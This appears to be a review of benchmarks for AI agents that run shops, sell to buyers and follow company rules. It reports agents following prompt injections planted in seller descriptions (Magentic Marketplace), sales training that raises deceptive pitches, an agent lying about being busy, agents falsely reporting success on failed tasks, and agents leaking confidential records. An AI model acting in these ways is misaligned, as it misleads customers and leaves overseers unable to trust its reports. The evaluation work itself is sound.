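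Attribution also shows how two models handled a sudden tariff increase. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate and stopped selling to the United States. It later resumed on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff, and the linked order earned $2,136. MiniMax M2.5 charged one price everywhere and resumed sales without checking the new rate, and its order lost $34. The two orders may have differed in size, so we can't treat the gap between their results as the value of checking the tariff.

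Accounts also can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If it cuts a price and sells 20 units, it might have sold 15 of them without the cut. To answer such questions, Pan and colleagues can save the whole simulation, including the agent's memory and files, and continue from the same point with a different action or model.

In one experiment on delayed feedback, Qwen 3.8 Max Preview ran the shop in six continuations at a time, and the best two were kept every five days. The final net worth was $108,878. When the best continuations were chosen every day instead, it was $93,111, about the same as the best of six ordinary runs. The state that looks best after one day often isn't the best start for the rest of the year, because an agent that has just bought good stock may look worse than one that has bought nothing. The experiment covers only one model in one market,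 so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Testing whether neglect pays

The third tool addresses construct validity. A high score would mean little if an agent could earn it by ignoring customers or exploiting a quirk of the simulation. Pan and colleagues test for this with *ablations*, experiments that change one part of a system and keep the rest the same. They wrote programs that run the shop sensibly, then replaced one behaviour at a time with neglect or a shortcut. These are the average final net worths in some of the tests:

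| Area | Sensible behaviour | Neglect or shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing stock | $144,069 | $80,433 (buying only the cheapest products); $65,816 (buying in bulk without evidence) |
| Pricing | $144,069 | $93,806 (very high prices); $35,697 (prices near purchase cost) |
| Market events | $115,791 | $109,183 (acting on every rumour); $91,883 (ignoring events) |
| Tariffs | $99,899 | $70,267 (ignoring tariffs) |
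| Unexpected incidents | $106,693 | $103,106 (ignoring incidents); $74,264 (chasing misleading signals) |
| Customer inquiries | $90,601 | $86,728 (ignoring inquiries) |

The stock and pricing results show convincingly that an agent can't do well in this market by maximizing either sales or prices. Prices near purchase cost brought in 573 orders but lost money on them, while very high prices kept a healthy margin but brought in only 48 orders.

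Other parts of the job matter much less to the score. A program that ignored every customer inquiry lost only about 4% of its final net worth, and one that ignored unexpected incidents lost about 3%. Keeping a list of preferred suppliers brought no benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of the inquiries it answered into sales, the highest share of any model, but finished seventh overall. For an owner who cares about service, the separate customer-service measures are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking.

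Ablations also cover only the shortcuts the designers thought of. A capable agent may find others, as some did with refund requests in Vending-Bench.

### Pricing and capacity in CEO-Bench

CEO-Bench, the simulated software company from June 2026, has no stock to order, but its agent faces a similar problem with computing capacity. If customers use more than the company has bought, the service becomes overloaded:

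overload = total use ÷ capacity − 1

If capacity is 10,000 units a day and use is 12,000, the overload is 0.2. Overload makes the product seem worse to customers, and customers who pay more expect higher quality. An agent that raises prices just as growth overloads its servers can therefore lose customers for both reasons. Excess capacity also costs money, as unsold stock does.

The fixed-price rule that beat every model in CEO-Bench simply adjusts capacity to recent use. The models could do far more elaborate analysis, but many failed to keep the money they had earned. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through one simulation, yet its best completed run ended with $33,260.

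Chen and colleagues also varied the difficulty. The task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they removed the competitor, so much of the difficulty seems to come from a market that keeps changing. Even when they shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished with more money than it started with.

### Do the rankings agree?

Several models were tested on all three benchmarks. If the benchmarks measure a general ability to run a business, they should rank these models in a similar order.

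| Model | E-Commerce Bench (18 models) | Business Arena (15 models) | CEO-Bench (16 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 5 | 9 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 1 | not tested |

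GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were among the top three on E-Commerce Bench, Business Arena and CEO-Bench. The order of the other models varies a lot between benchmarks. Across the 13 models that E-Commerce Bench and Business Arena share, the rank correlation is about 0.47. With so few models, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in ten. Much of the disagreement comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and without it the correlation rises to 0.73. CEO-Bench is harder to compare because it ranks each model by its best run, while the other two use averages.

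Gemini 3.1 Pro won Business Arena but went bankrupt in two of its five runs on E-Commerce Bench. The rules for unsold stock may be part of the reason. In Business Arena, an agent can sell excess stock back for 85% of its cost, and it can also borrow money. In one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock, but it sold the slow products and continued trading. In E-Commerce Bench, clearing unsold stock recovers only 10% of its cost. An agent that buys boldly could therefore do very well in Business Arena and fail in E-Commerce Bench. An owner would need to know which benchmark's rules are closer to her own business before relying on either ranking.

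Fan and colleagues have a possible conflict of interest because they work mainly in Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops the Qwen models. They disclose that Qwen3.8-Max-Preview is their own model. They rank it first among models with publicly available weights and fifth overall, and it also leads on their learning measure. Business Arena, from a different Alibaba team called Accio, ranks the same model ninth. Chen and colleagues are at Princeton University and had no model of their own to rank.

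The difference between fifth and ninth place isn't evidence of favouritism, since Gemini 3.5 Flash moved eight places in the other direction. Older Qwen models also did badly on E-Commerce Bench, and one came last. But a team that develops both a model and a test may unintentionally tune one to the other, and it chooses which measures to report. The code of E-Commerce Bench is public, so outside researchers can repeat the runs.

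## Selling to buyers: marketplace tests of persuasion

In Vending-Bench, RetailBench and E-Commerce Bench, a formula determines what customers buy, so an agent can't persuade them. A real sales agent talks to buyers and can win a sale by informing or misleading them. A benchmark that counts only sales doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from deception, and it may even give the less honest agent a higher score, because a false claim can match whatever the buyer hopes to hear.

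### When more sales mean less profit

Suppose the owner of the kettle shop tries two agents, each with 1,000 visitors. A kettle sells for $35 and costs her $20, so each sale earns $15. Agent A describes the kettles accurately. Agent B falsely tells anyone who hesitates that the kettle keeps water hot for six hours. Each return costs the shop $40: the $15 profit, the $20 she paid for a kettle that she can't resell, and $5 in postage. Each complaint takes $10 of her time.

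| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Kettles sold | 100 | 120 |
| Profit before returns | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| Kettles returned | 5 | 30 |
| Cost of returns | $200 | $1,200 |
| Complaints | 2 | 15 |
| Cost of complaints | $20 | $150 |
| Final profit | $1,280 | $450 |

A benchmark that counts sales would rank B first, but A earns almost three times as much in the end. Even without the complaints, B earns less than A once 13 of its 120 customers return their kettles.

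If only eight do, however, B stays ahead, and the owner profits from the lie while the other misled customers keep a kettle that doesn't do what they wanted. Returns understate dishonesty whenever buyers don't notice it or don't bother to send the product back. A benchmark can therefore also check the agent's claims against the product's description, or check whether buyers got what they needed.

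### Scoring sales conversations

*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SalesLLM, a benchmark of sales conversations in which agents sell consumer goods and financial services to simulated customers in 1,805 scenarios. The final score is the average of two scores out of 10. A small language model trained on real marketing dialogues rates how likely the customer is to buy, and a larger model rates the agent's technique, such as whether it found out the customer's needs, answered objections and agreed on a next step.

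Neither score depends on whether the agent's claims are true. An agent gets credit for answering an objection if it gives specific evidence and the customer's worry eases, so invented evidence could earn the same credit as real evidence.

*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, 2026) tests how well agents sell smartphones to twelve types of resistant buyer. Of the four models compared, the small Phi-3.5-mini had the highest conversion rate, making a sale in 70.7% of conversations. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model explained the phones well or promised too much.

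*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much fuller set of measures from a trial on 100 live websites. The trial randomly assigned most of its 14.8 million visitors to the sales agent Javo, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or no agent. Revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% with no agent, and complaints did not rise.

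Human auditors also read a sample of the conversations and found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. Among visitors who chatted, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's.

These results need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum founded the company that operates Javo, and does not claim that the study had independent statistical review or was registered in advance. The paper also gives two different thresholds, −10% and −7%, for its comparison with human sales staff. Its list of measures would still suit a simulated benchmark well.

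One of Tannenbaum's experiments suggests that a sales score can miss a decline in how well an agent follows rules. Javo's training included 34,000 examples that taught it to respect limits, such as not inventing discounts or product features. A version trained without these examples scored 7.13 on SalesLLM, compared with 7.01 for the full version. On a separate test of following a shop's policies, it scored 58, compared with 73 for the full version. The difference on SalesLLM is too small to be reliable, but a company that chose by that score alone would have no reason to pick the version that follows policies better.

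Honesty can also reduce sales. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals, in which purchases fell by more than 79.7% when a chatbot disclosed at the start that it was not human. Customers may be less wary of chatbots now, but a benchmark that measures only sales could still reward an agent for hiding that it is not human.

### Magentic Marketplace

Buyers may also send an agent to shop for them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), built at Microsoft, simulates a market in which each customer and each business has its own agent. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

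The customer's agent first searches for suitable businesses, then messages some of them to ask about prices and features, such as outdoor seating. A business can answer and send a formal proposal that lists the items and the price. The customer's agent completes the purchase by paying for a proposal.

Bansal and colleagues score each purchase by how much the customer gains:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

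Fit is 1 if the order meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants tacos and outdoor seating, and the tacos cost $10 on average, so their value to her is $20. If her agent pays $9 at a restaurant that has both, she gains $11. If it pays $8 at a restaurant without outdoor seating, she loses $8. *Consumer welfare* is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases. A restaurant that talks an agent into an unsuitable order adds a sale but lowers consumer welfare.

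When the search always returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer welfare. Agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search. As the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may explain part of its decline. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they found.

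The agents also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. GPT-4.1 had the weakest bias, but in the contractor market it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3% of the time. This bias hurts customers when a better offer arrives later. In such a market, a business may gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its prices or improving its service.

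Bansal and colleagues tested agents' resistance to dishonest selling by adding manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. They tried false credentials, invented popularity, fear of competitors and *prompt injection*, text that imitates an instruction to the agent reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though a strong prompt injection won an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments from Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often won every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The two small models were also vulnerable to false credentials and invented popularity.

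GPT-4o coped best with long lists of results but was among the easiest to manipulate, so an owner can't judge a shopping agent only by the consumer welfare it achieves when sellers are honest. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist manipulation better. The agents also didn't learn from earlier purchases, so a business that cheated a customer lost no future orders.

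### Training a model to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* tests whether training an agent to sell makes it less honest. Earlier research cited in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, because it found that fabricated content was often more persuasive.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches from the Amazon descriptions of 1,024 electronic products. Each model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all the customers, each with a different personality and background. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

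El and Zou used the customers' choices to train the model in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained it only on the pitch that most customers preferred. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. They then tested the trained models on 1,024 other products.

GPT-4o compared each pitch with the original product description to detect false claims. For example, one trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the description did not mention silicone. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human judgement on 18 of 20 sample pitches.

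The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. Each customer had to choose one of two pitches, so the "sales" figure means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the choices against the original model's, where 50% would be a tie, rather than that customers made more purchases. The table shows the results with text feedback for two simulated audiences, one of customers with written biographies and one of customers with only basic details such as age and income.

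| Model and audience | Choices won against the original model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biographies | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, basic details | 57.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen, biographies | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, basic details | 57.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The 14.0% rise in the first row, from 2.28% to 2.60%, is about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. That is within measurement noise. When El and Zou repeated the check on the original Llama model, the share of misleading pitches varied between 1.76% and 2.54%. The increase in the second row is more convincing. It is about 12 more pitches, and every check of the trained model found more misleading pitches than any check of the original.

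Dishonesty also doesn't explain most of the improvement in sales. In the first row, 2.6% of the pitches were misleading. Even if customers had chosen all of these, rather than the half expected from a tie, that would have added only 1.3 percentage points. The model gained 5.9 points, so most of the gain must come from pitches that GPT-4o considered accurate. With the other audience, Qwen improved just as much with almost no rise in misleading pitches.

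El and Zou conclude that competition for customers makes models less honest, and they found larger increases in false or harmful content in some of their election and social media tests. Their sales results support a weaker conclusion, that training on customers' choices can increase deception but a model can also learn to sell more without it.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents bargained over employees' belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then bargained for each of them on Slack. The employees could not step in or approve deals. In the market where employees actually exchanged the goods afterward, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

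Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time for research. In two of the four markets, every participant had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant was equally likely to get Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, where the median price was $12, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or the chance of a sale.

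People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their overall results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three if people had no real preference.

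The employees never exchanged goods in the mixed markets, though, so they were rating hypothetical deals. They may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. Still, buyers' satisfaction, like refunds, is a weak measure of how well an agent served them.

Anthropic did not score the agents' honesty. One agent falsely said that it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place. Another bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which would raise a count of deals but not a measure of suitability. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and agents may have more reason to deceive in real markets.

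### Do simulated buyers behave like people?

El and Zou also tested their results on people, showing them pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the model trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as the 55.9% among simulated customers. This is good evidence that simulated customers can predict which of two descriptions people prefer. But the participants had to choose a description and spent no money, whereas most real shoppers can leave without buying anything.

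*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) compares real customers, who could leave, with simulated ones. A Chinese matchmaking service had used a language model to sell its services to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Of the 2,790 recorded conversations, 793 ended in a payment. In a sample of 374, Chen gave a second language model the real conversation up to some point and asked it to write the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

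The simulated parents were realistic when the real parent eventually bought, but too interested when the real parent did not. Among the real non-buyers, 25.1% of messages showed resistance and 21.9% showed the parent considering a purchase. In the messages simulated for these parents, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?"

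These errors make pushy selling look better than it is. After a sales pitch, real parents seemed to be considering a purchase 45% of the time and simulated parents 75% of the time. After a neutral question, the two groups differed by about one percentage point. An agent that makes many pitches could therefore score well with simulated buyers but drive real ones away.

Chen also tried telling the simulated parents that they could be uninterested or impatient. This largely corrected the error for non-buyers but made the simulated buyers more reluctant than real ones. The model could act uninterested but couldn't tell which parents should be. The study covers only one service in one culture, and a language model classified all the messages. But other researchers have found similar problems. Chen cites a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users were too cooperative and made the agents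 look more successful than they were. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers completed about as many tasks as people did, in a similar number of messages, but chose different products.

Su and colleagues tried to make SalesLLM's customers more realistic by training a model called CustomerLM on more than 8,000 sales conversations. It slipped into the salesperson's role about half as often as GPT-4o did. Human ratings of the conversations had a correlation of 0.86 with the benchmark's scores. But the customers in those conversations were simulated, so the correlation doesn't show that real customers would have reacted the same way.

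Scores also depend heavily on which model plays the customer. According to Tannenbaum, models' scores on SalesLLM's English scenarios when CustomerLM plays the customer have a correlation of only 0.24 with their scores when GPT-4o does. A company using this benchmark to pick a sales agent could easily choose a different agent if another model played the buyers.

Tannenbaum's study also tested the same agents on both simulated and real customers, which is rare. Javo did better than GPT-5.2 on SalesLLM and sold more on the live websites. This is only weak evidence that the simulation predicts real sales, because with two agents the rankings would match half the time by chance.

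## Following company rules and seeking approval: tau-bench, CRMArena-Pro and AutomationBench

A sales agent that invents a discount misleads the customer and exceeds its authority. Benchmarks of customer service and office work test whether agents stay within their authority more directly than the shop simulations do. They give the agent company rules and check whether it follows them, and a few also check whether it escalates when it should.

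### When to ask

An agent can ask for approval too rarely or too often. Suppose a shop receives 100 refund requests, 10 of which need a manager's approval. A needless escalation costs $2 of the manager's time, and an unauthorised refund costs $150.

| Agent | Unauthorised refunds | Needless escalations | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 90% | $1,500 |
| Escalates everything | 0 | 90 | 10% | $180 |
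| Misses one case and escalates five needlessly | 1 | 5 | 94% | $160 |
| Misses none and escalates 40 needlessly | 0 | 40 | 60% | $80 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts both kinds of error equally. The agent with 94% accuracy costs twice as much as the one with 60%, and almost all of its cost comes from a single refund.

The two costs also determine how sure an agent should be before it acts alone. If a request needs approval with probability p, paying the refund without asking costs $150 × p on average, and escalating costs $2 × (1 − p). Escalating is cheaper whenever p is above 2/152, or about 1.3%, so the agent should act alone only when it is almost 99% sure that no approval is needed. If an unauthorised refund cost only $10, the threshold would rise to about 17%, and approving everything ($100) would be cheaper than escalating everything ($180).

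How often an agent should escalate to a person therefore depends on the company. If a benchmark reports missed and needless escalations separately, an owner can decide how much each kind of error matters to her business, but most benchmarks combine them in one success rate.

### A return request in tau-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), usually written tau-bench, introduced the design that many later benchmarks copied. An agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, with a policy document, a set of tools and access to a database. A language model plays the customer and follows a hidden script. The retail version has 115 tasks and a database of 1,000 orders, and the airline version has 50 tasks and 2,000 reservations.

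In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Her script has her ask how much each option would save, then choose the one that saves more.

A correct run goes roughly like this. The agent identifies her by name and postcode, looks up the order and sees that it has been delivered. It finds that returning the bottle would refund $54.04 and works out that the exchange would save $41.64. It tells her both amounts, and she chooses the return. The agent asks her to confirm, as the policy requires. Then it calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle and her credit card, and the order's status changes to "return requested".

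The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, an agent that enters a payment method missing from the customer's profile gets an error. The tools don't check the other rules, so the agent has to apply them correctly. The airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters.

Tau-bench scores each conversation with an *end-state check*, a program that compares the final contents of the database with those a correct run should leave. The agent passes Mei's task if its replies contain both amounts and the return is the only change to the database. It can word its replies in any way and look up records in any order.

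This check can miss a skipped approval. If the agent returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, the database ends up the same, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the run would pass. The check can also miss a needless escalation, because the tool that transfers a customer to a person doesn't change the database. When the agent should refuse a request, transferring the customer instead leaves the same records as a correct refusal, so the score doesn't reflect the manager's wasted $2.

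### What the early scores measured

GPT-4o was the best of twelve models on tau-bench in 2024, with a success rate of 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues ran it without the policy document, its retail score fell by only 4.4 points, while its airline score fell by 22.4. GPT-4o apparently solved most of those retail tasks by common sense, so its retail score was weaker evidence than its airline score of whether it would follow an unusual company rule.

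They also examined 36 retail failures that were the agent's fault. In 55%, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25%, it made the wrong decision, often because it misunderstood a rule, and in 19% it completed only part of the request. One customer wanted to exchange two items from an order. The agent could use the exchange tool only once, so the policy required it to collect all the items first. Instead, it exchanged one item immediately and could not exchange the other. The customer had approved this step without knowing the rule, so her approval did not prevent the mistake.

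Current models do far better. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), a page that collects published scores, ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first in August with 91.9%. The original airline scores are less reliable because 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys, according to Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. One agent scored 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

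### Rules that the agent has to find

Most companies have more rules than fit on a few pages, so their staff have to know where to look. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds a bank to tau-bench to test whether agents can find the rules they need. The bank's rules are spread over about 700 linked documents, which the agent has to search while it talks to the customer and updates accounts.

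The banking tasks proved much harder than the shop tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback, describes 97 banking tasks and cites published results of about 25% for leading models. When researchers put the necessary documents in the instructions, the best models still reached only about 40%, so finding the right rule was only part of the difficulty.

Scores have roughly doubled since then. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%, according to the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models. The gap between first and third place is smaller than one task in 97, so their order isn't meaningful. All three scores are far below the 91.9% on tau-bench's retail tasks. An owner who saw only that higher figure could easily overestimate how well an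 agent would apply the rules of a company with a large, disorganised handbook.

*τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can build a customer service agent for an airline, shop, phone company or bank. It scores the finished agent in conversations with customers. In some of the 53 tasks, a simulated client knows part of the requirements and reveals them only when the model asks. This resembles real deployment, where an agent can't follow an approval rule that nobody told its developer about. In ten tasks, the client's software contains faults that the model has to discover.

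### CRMArena-Pro

Customer relationship management (CRM) software holds a company's records of customers, sales and complaints. Researchers at Salesforce, which sells CRM software, built a benchmark around two fictional companies, one selling to other businesses and one to consumers. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 kinds of task in customer service, sales and quoting. For example, an agent might choose the team that should handle a customer's complaint, extract useful information from recorded sales calls, or check whether the combination of products proposed in a quote breaks a company rule.

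Agents in CRMArena-Pro can search the companies' records but not change them. To route a complaint, an agent answers with the name of a team, and for most such tasks a program checks whether the answer matches the correct one exactly. CRMArena-Pro is therefore closer to a question-answering test than tau-bench is. It measures whether an agent can work out what the rules require, but not whether it would follow them.

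Each task comes in two versions. In the *single-turn* version, the agent gets the whole request at once. In the *multi-turn* version, a simulated user reveals the details gradually, so the agent has to ask questions. Huang and colleagues summarise the results as a fall from about 58% to 35%, but those two figures come from different companies. The 58% is the best single-turn score at the consumer company, and the 35% is the best multi-turn score for a model at the business supplier apart from rounding. Both belong to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose like-for-like results were:

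| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Business supplier, single-turn | Business supplier, multi-turn | Consumer company, single-turn | Consumer company, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out workflows | 83.0% | 54.5% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Checking policy | 41.0% | 27.0% | 42.0% | 25.8% |
| All four skills | 54.1% | 35.1% | 58.3% | 30.0% |

The overall score fell by 19 points at one company and 28 at the other. Huang and colleagues read 20 of the model's failed conversations and found that it had not obtained all the information it needed in nine, while the simulated user was at fault in only one. Models that asked more questions also tended to do better. An agent that decides too early may also mishandle approvals, since it has to know the facts of a case to tell whether approval is needed.

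Even when it had the whole request, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong more than half the time about whether a quote, a solution or a sales lead met the company's rules. It was much better at carrying out workflows, where it could usually apply the stated procedure.

These results are now old, and newer models might score much higher. The 2026 journal version of *CRMArena-Pro* gives the same headline figures. The evidence that the benchmark is realistic is also only indirect. About two thirds of the professionals who tried the business supplier's system rated it realistic or highly realistic, compared with 62.3% for the consumer company's system. Those ratings show that the records look familiar to people who use such software, but they don't show whether the scores predict how an agent would perform with real customers.

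### Keeping secrets

CRMArena-Pro also tests whether agents refuse to reveal confidential information. Some requests are for another customer's phone number or order details. Others are for internal sales figures or company knowledge such as unpublished prices. The agent should refuse all of them, and GPT-4o judges whether it did.

With the standard instructions, no model refused more than 2.9% of the requests. Huang and colleagues then added an explicit rule that agents should decline requests for sensitive information. Refusals rose to 24.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% for GPT-4o mini in the single-turn version, but rose less in longer conversations. The rule hardly affected Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, which refused 1.7% of the time.

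A low score under the standard instructions is easier to excuse for some requests than others. A new employee would know not to give out a stranger's phone number, but someone would have to tell her that the criteria for a promising sales lead are secret. The results with the explicit rule are more worrying because most models still revealed the information most of the time.

The evidence for a general trade-off between confidentiality and task performance is weak, although Huang and colleagues conclude that there is one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on two kinds of customer-facing task fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. But across the nine models, the average single-turn loss was less than one percentage point, and GPT-4o mini had the largest gain in refusals without any loss in performance. The multi-turn loss was larger, at about 2.5 points, though Llama 4 Maverick and o1 improved. The explicit rule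 seems worth including for most companies, but an owner should check how it affects the model she uses.

### AutomationBench

Office work often involves several applications at once. A customer's complaint may arrive by email, her contract may be in a CRM system, and the rule for handling the complaint may be in a spreadsheet. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on this kind of work in 47 simulated applications, with tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, a company that connects business applications, and based the tasks on real customers' requests, with all personal data removed.

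The agent gets one instruction and two tools. One tool searches the descriptions of about 500 operations, such as sending an email or updating a contact, and the other carries out the operations. In one task, a video meeting and a calendar event overlap. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and post a summary with both meeting numbers to a chat channel. It also has to check the inbox for emails that override the policy, though it isn't told to do this in the instruction.

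At that last step, an agent in a real company would have to judge whether the sender had the authority to change the policy, since both employees and fraudsters sometimes announce exceptions by email. A benchmark could test this by including some senders who lack that authority.

AutomationBench checks the end state of a task and gives an agent credit only if every part is correct. The check includes *negative assertions*, which specify things that must not have happened. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent has to send out news of a sale. The customer's parent company has an unresolved critical complaint, so the message must go to an escalation address and not to the head of sales, the small-business team or the general sales list. An agent might choose each of these wrong recipients after a different mistake. Without the negative assertions, an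 agent could pass by sending the message to everyone.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 9.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 9.6% and GPT-5.4 with 7.6%. These scores don't mean that agents fail 90% of ordinary office tasks, because Shepard and Salimans started from workflows that Zapier's customers had complained about and made tasks harder when models solved them too easily. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

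How the agents failed may matter more to an owner. Opus wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. An agent might process only some of the emails in a list, then write a summary as if it had finished. An owner can't rely on such an agent to escalate its own problems, because it doesn't detect them.

### How quickly AutomationBench scores rose

Artificial Analysis runs its own version, AutomationBench-AA, which gives partial credit. An agent that meets three of four objectives scores 75% on that task instead of zero. But if it breaks any of the task's *guardrails*, which are limits on what it may do, it scores zero regardless of how many objectives it meets. At the launch in July, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 42.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 42.1% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In finance, where an error is most likely to cost money directly, agents met only about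 half as many objectives as in support or operations.

Artificial Analysis ran 657 private tasks and reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.5% by September. The model completed every objective without breaking a guardrail on 41.6% of the tasks, compared with 32.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Claude Opus 5. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores matters to anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised. A partly finished task still saves work if a person checks the results, but otherwise the company may not discover the missing part until a customer complains.

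Scores on Zapier's own strict test rose too. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.3% on the test's private tasks, according to the *automation bench* page on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. That is about five times the best score in April. Better models probably explain most of the increase, but some of it may come from corrections to faulty tasks, which Shepard and Salimans planned to keep making.

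The guardrail rule comes closer to the refund example than a simple success rate does, because it scores exceeding a limit lower than leaving a job half done. But it treats all violations alike, so an agent that copies the wrong colleague into an email loses as much as one that makes an unauthorised payment.

### Refusing what is not allowed

A good test of authority includes requests that the agent should turn down. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak et al., 2026) includes 30 impossible tasks among its 1,150 tasks in customer service, human resources, IT and office software. Some would break a company rule, and others require a tool or resource that isn't available. The agent passes these tasks if it refuses and leaves the records unchanged. The ordinary tasks also limit authority. For example, only a team's owner may create a private channel.

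The best model refused cleanly only 53.9% of the time. With 30 tasks, the sampling error is about nine percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 40% or 70%, and either would be poor. If an agent in the refund example caught 53.9% of the ten requests that needed a manager and paid the rest, its unauthorised refunds would cost about $690, almost four times the cost of escalating everything.

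Success on the benchmark as a whole was also low. Claude Opus 4.5 came first among 14 models with 37.4%, and the best score in IT service, which has many rules, was 28.5%. When people wrote the plan for the agent, success rose by 14 to 35 points. So the agents could use the tools but often failed to work out which steps the situation and the rules required. All these models are from 2025 or early 2026.

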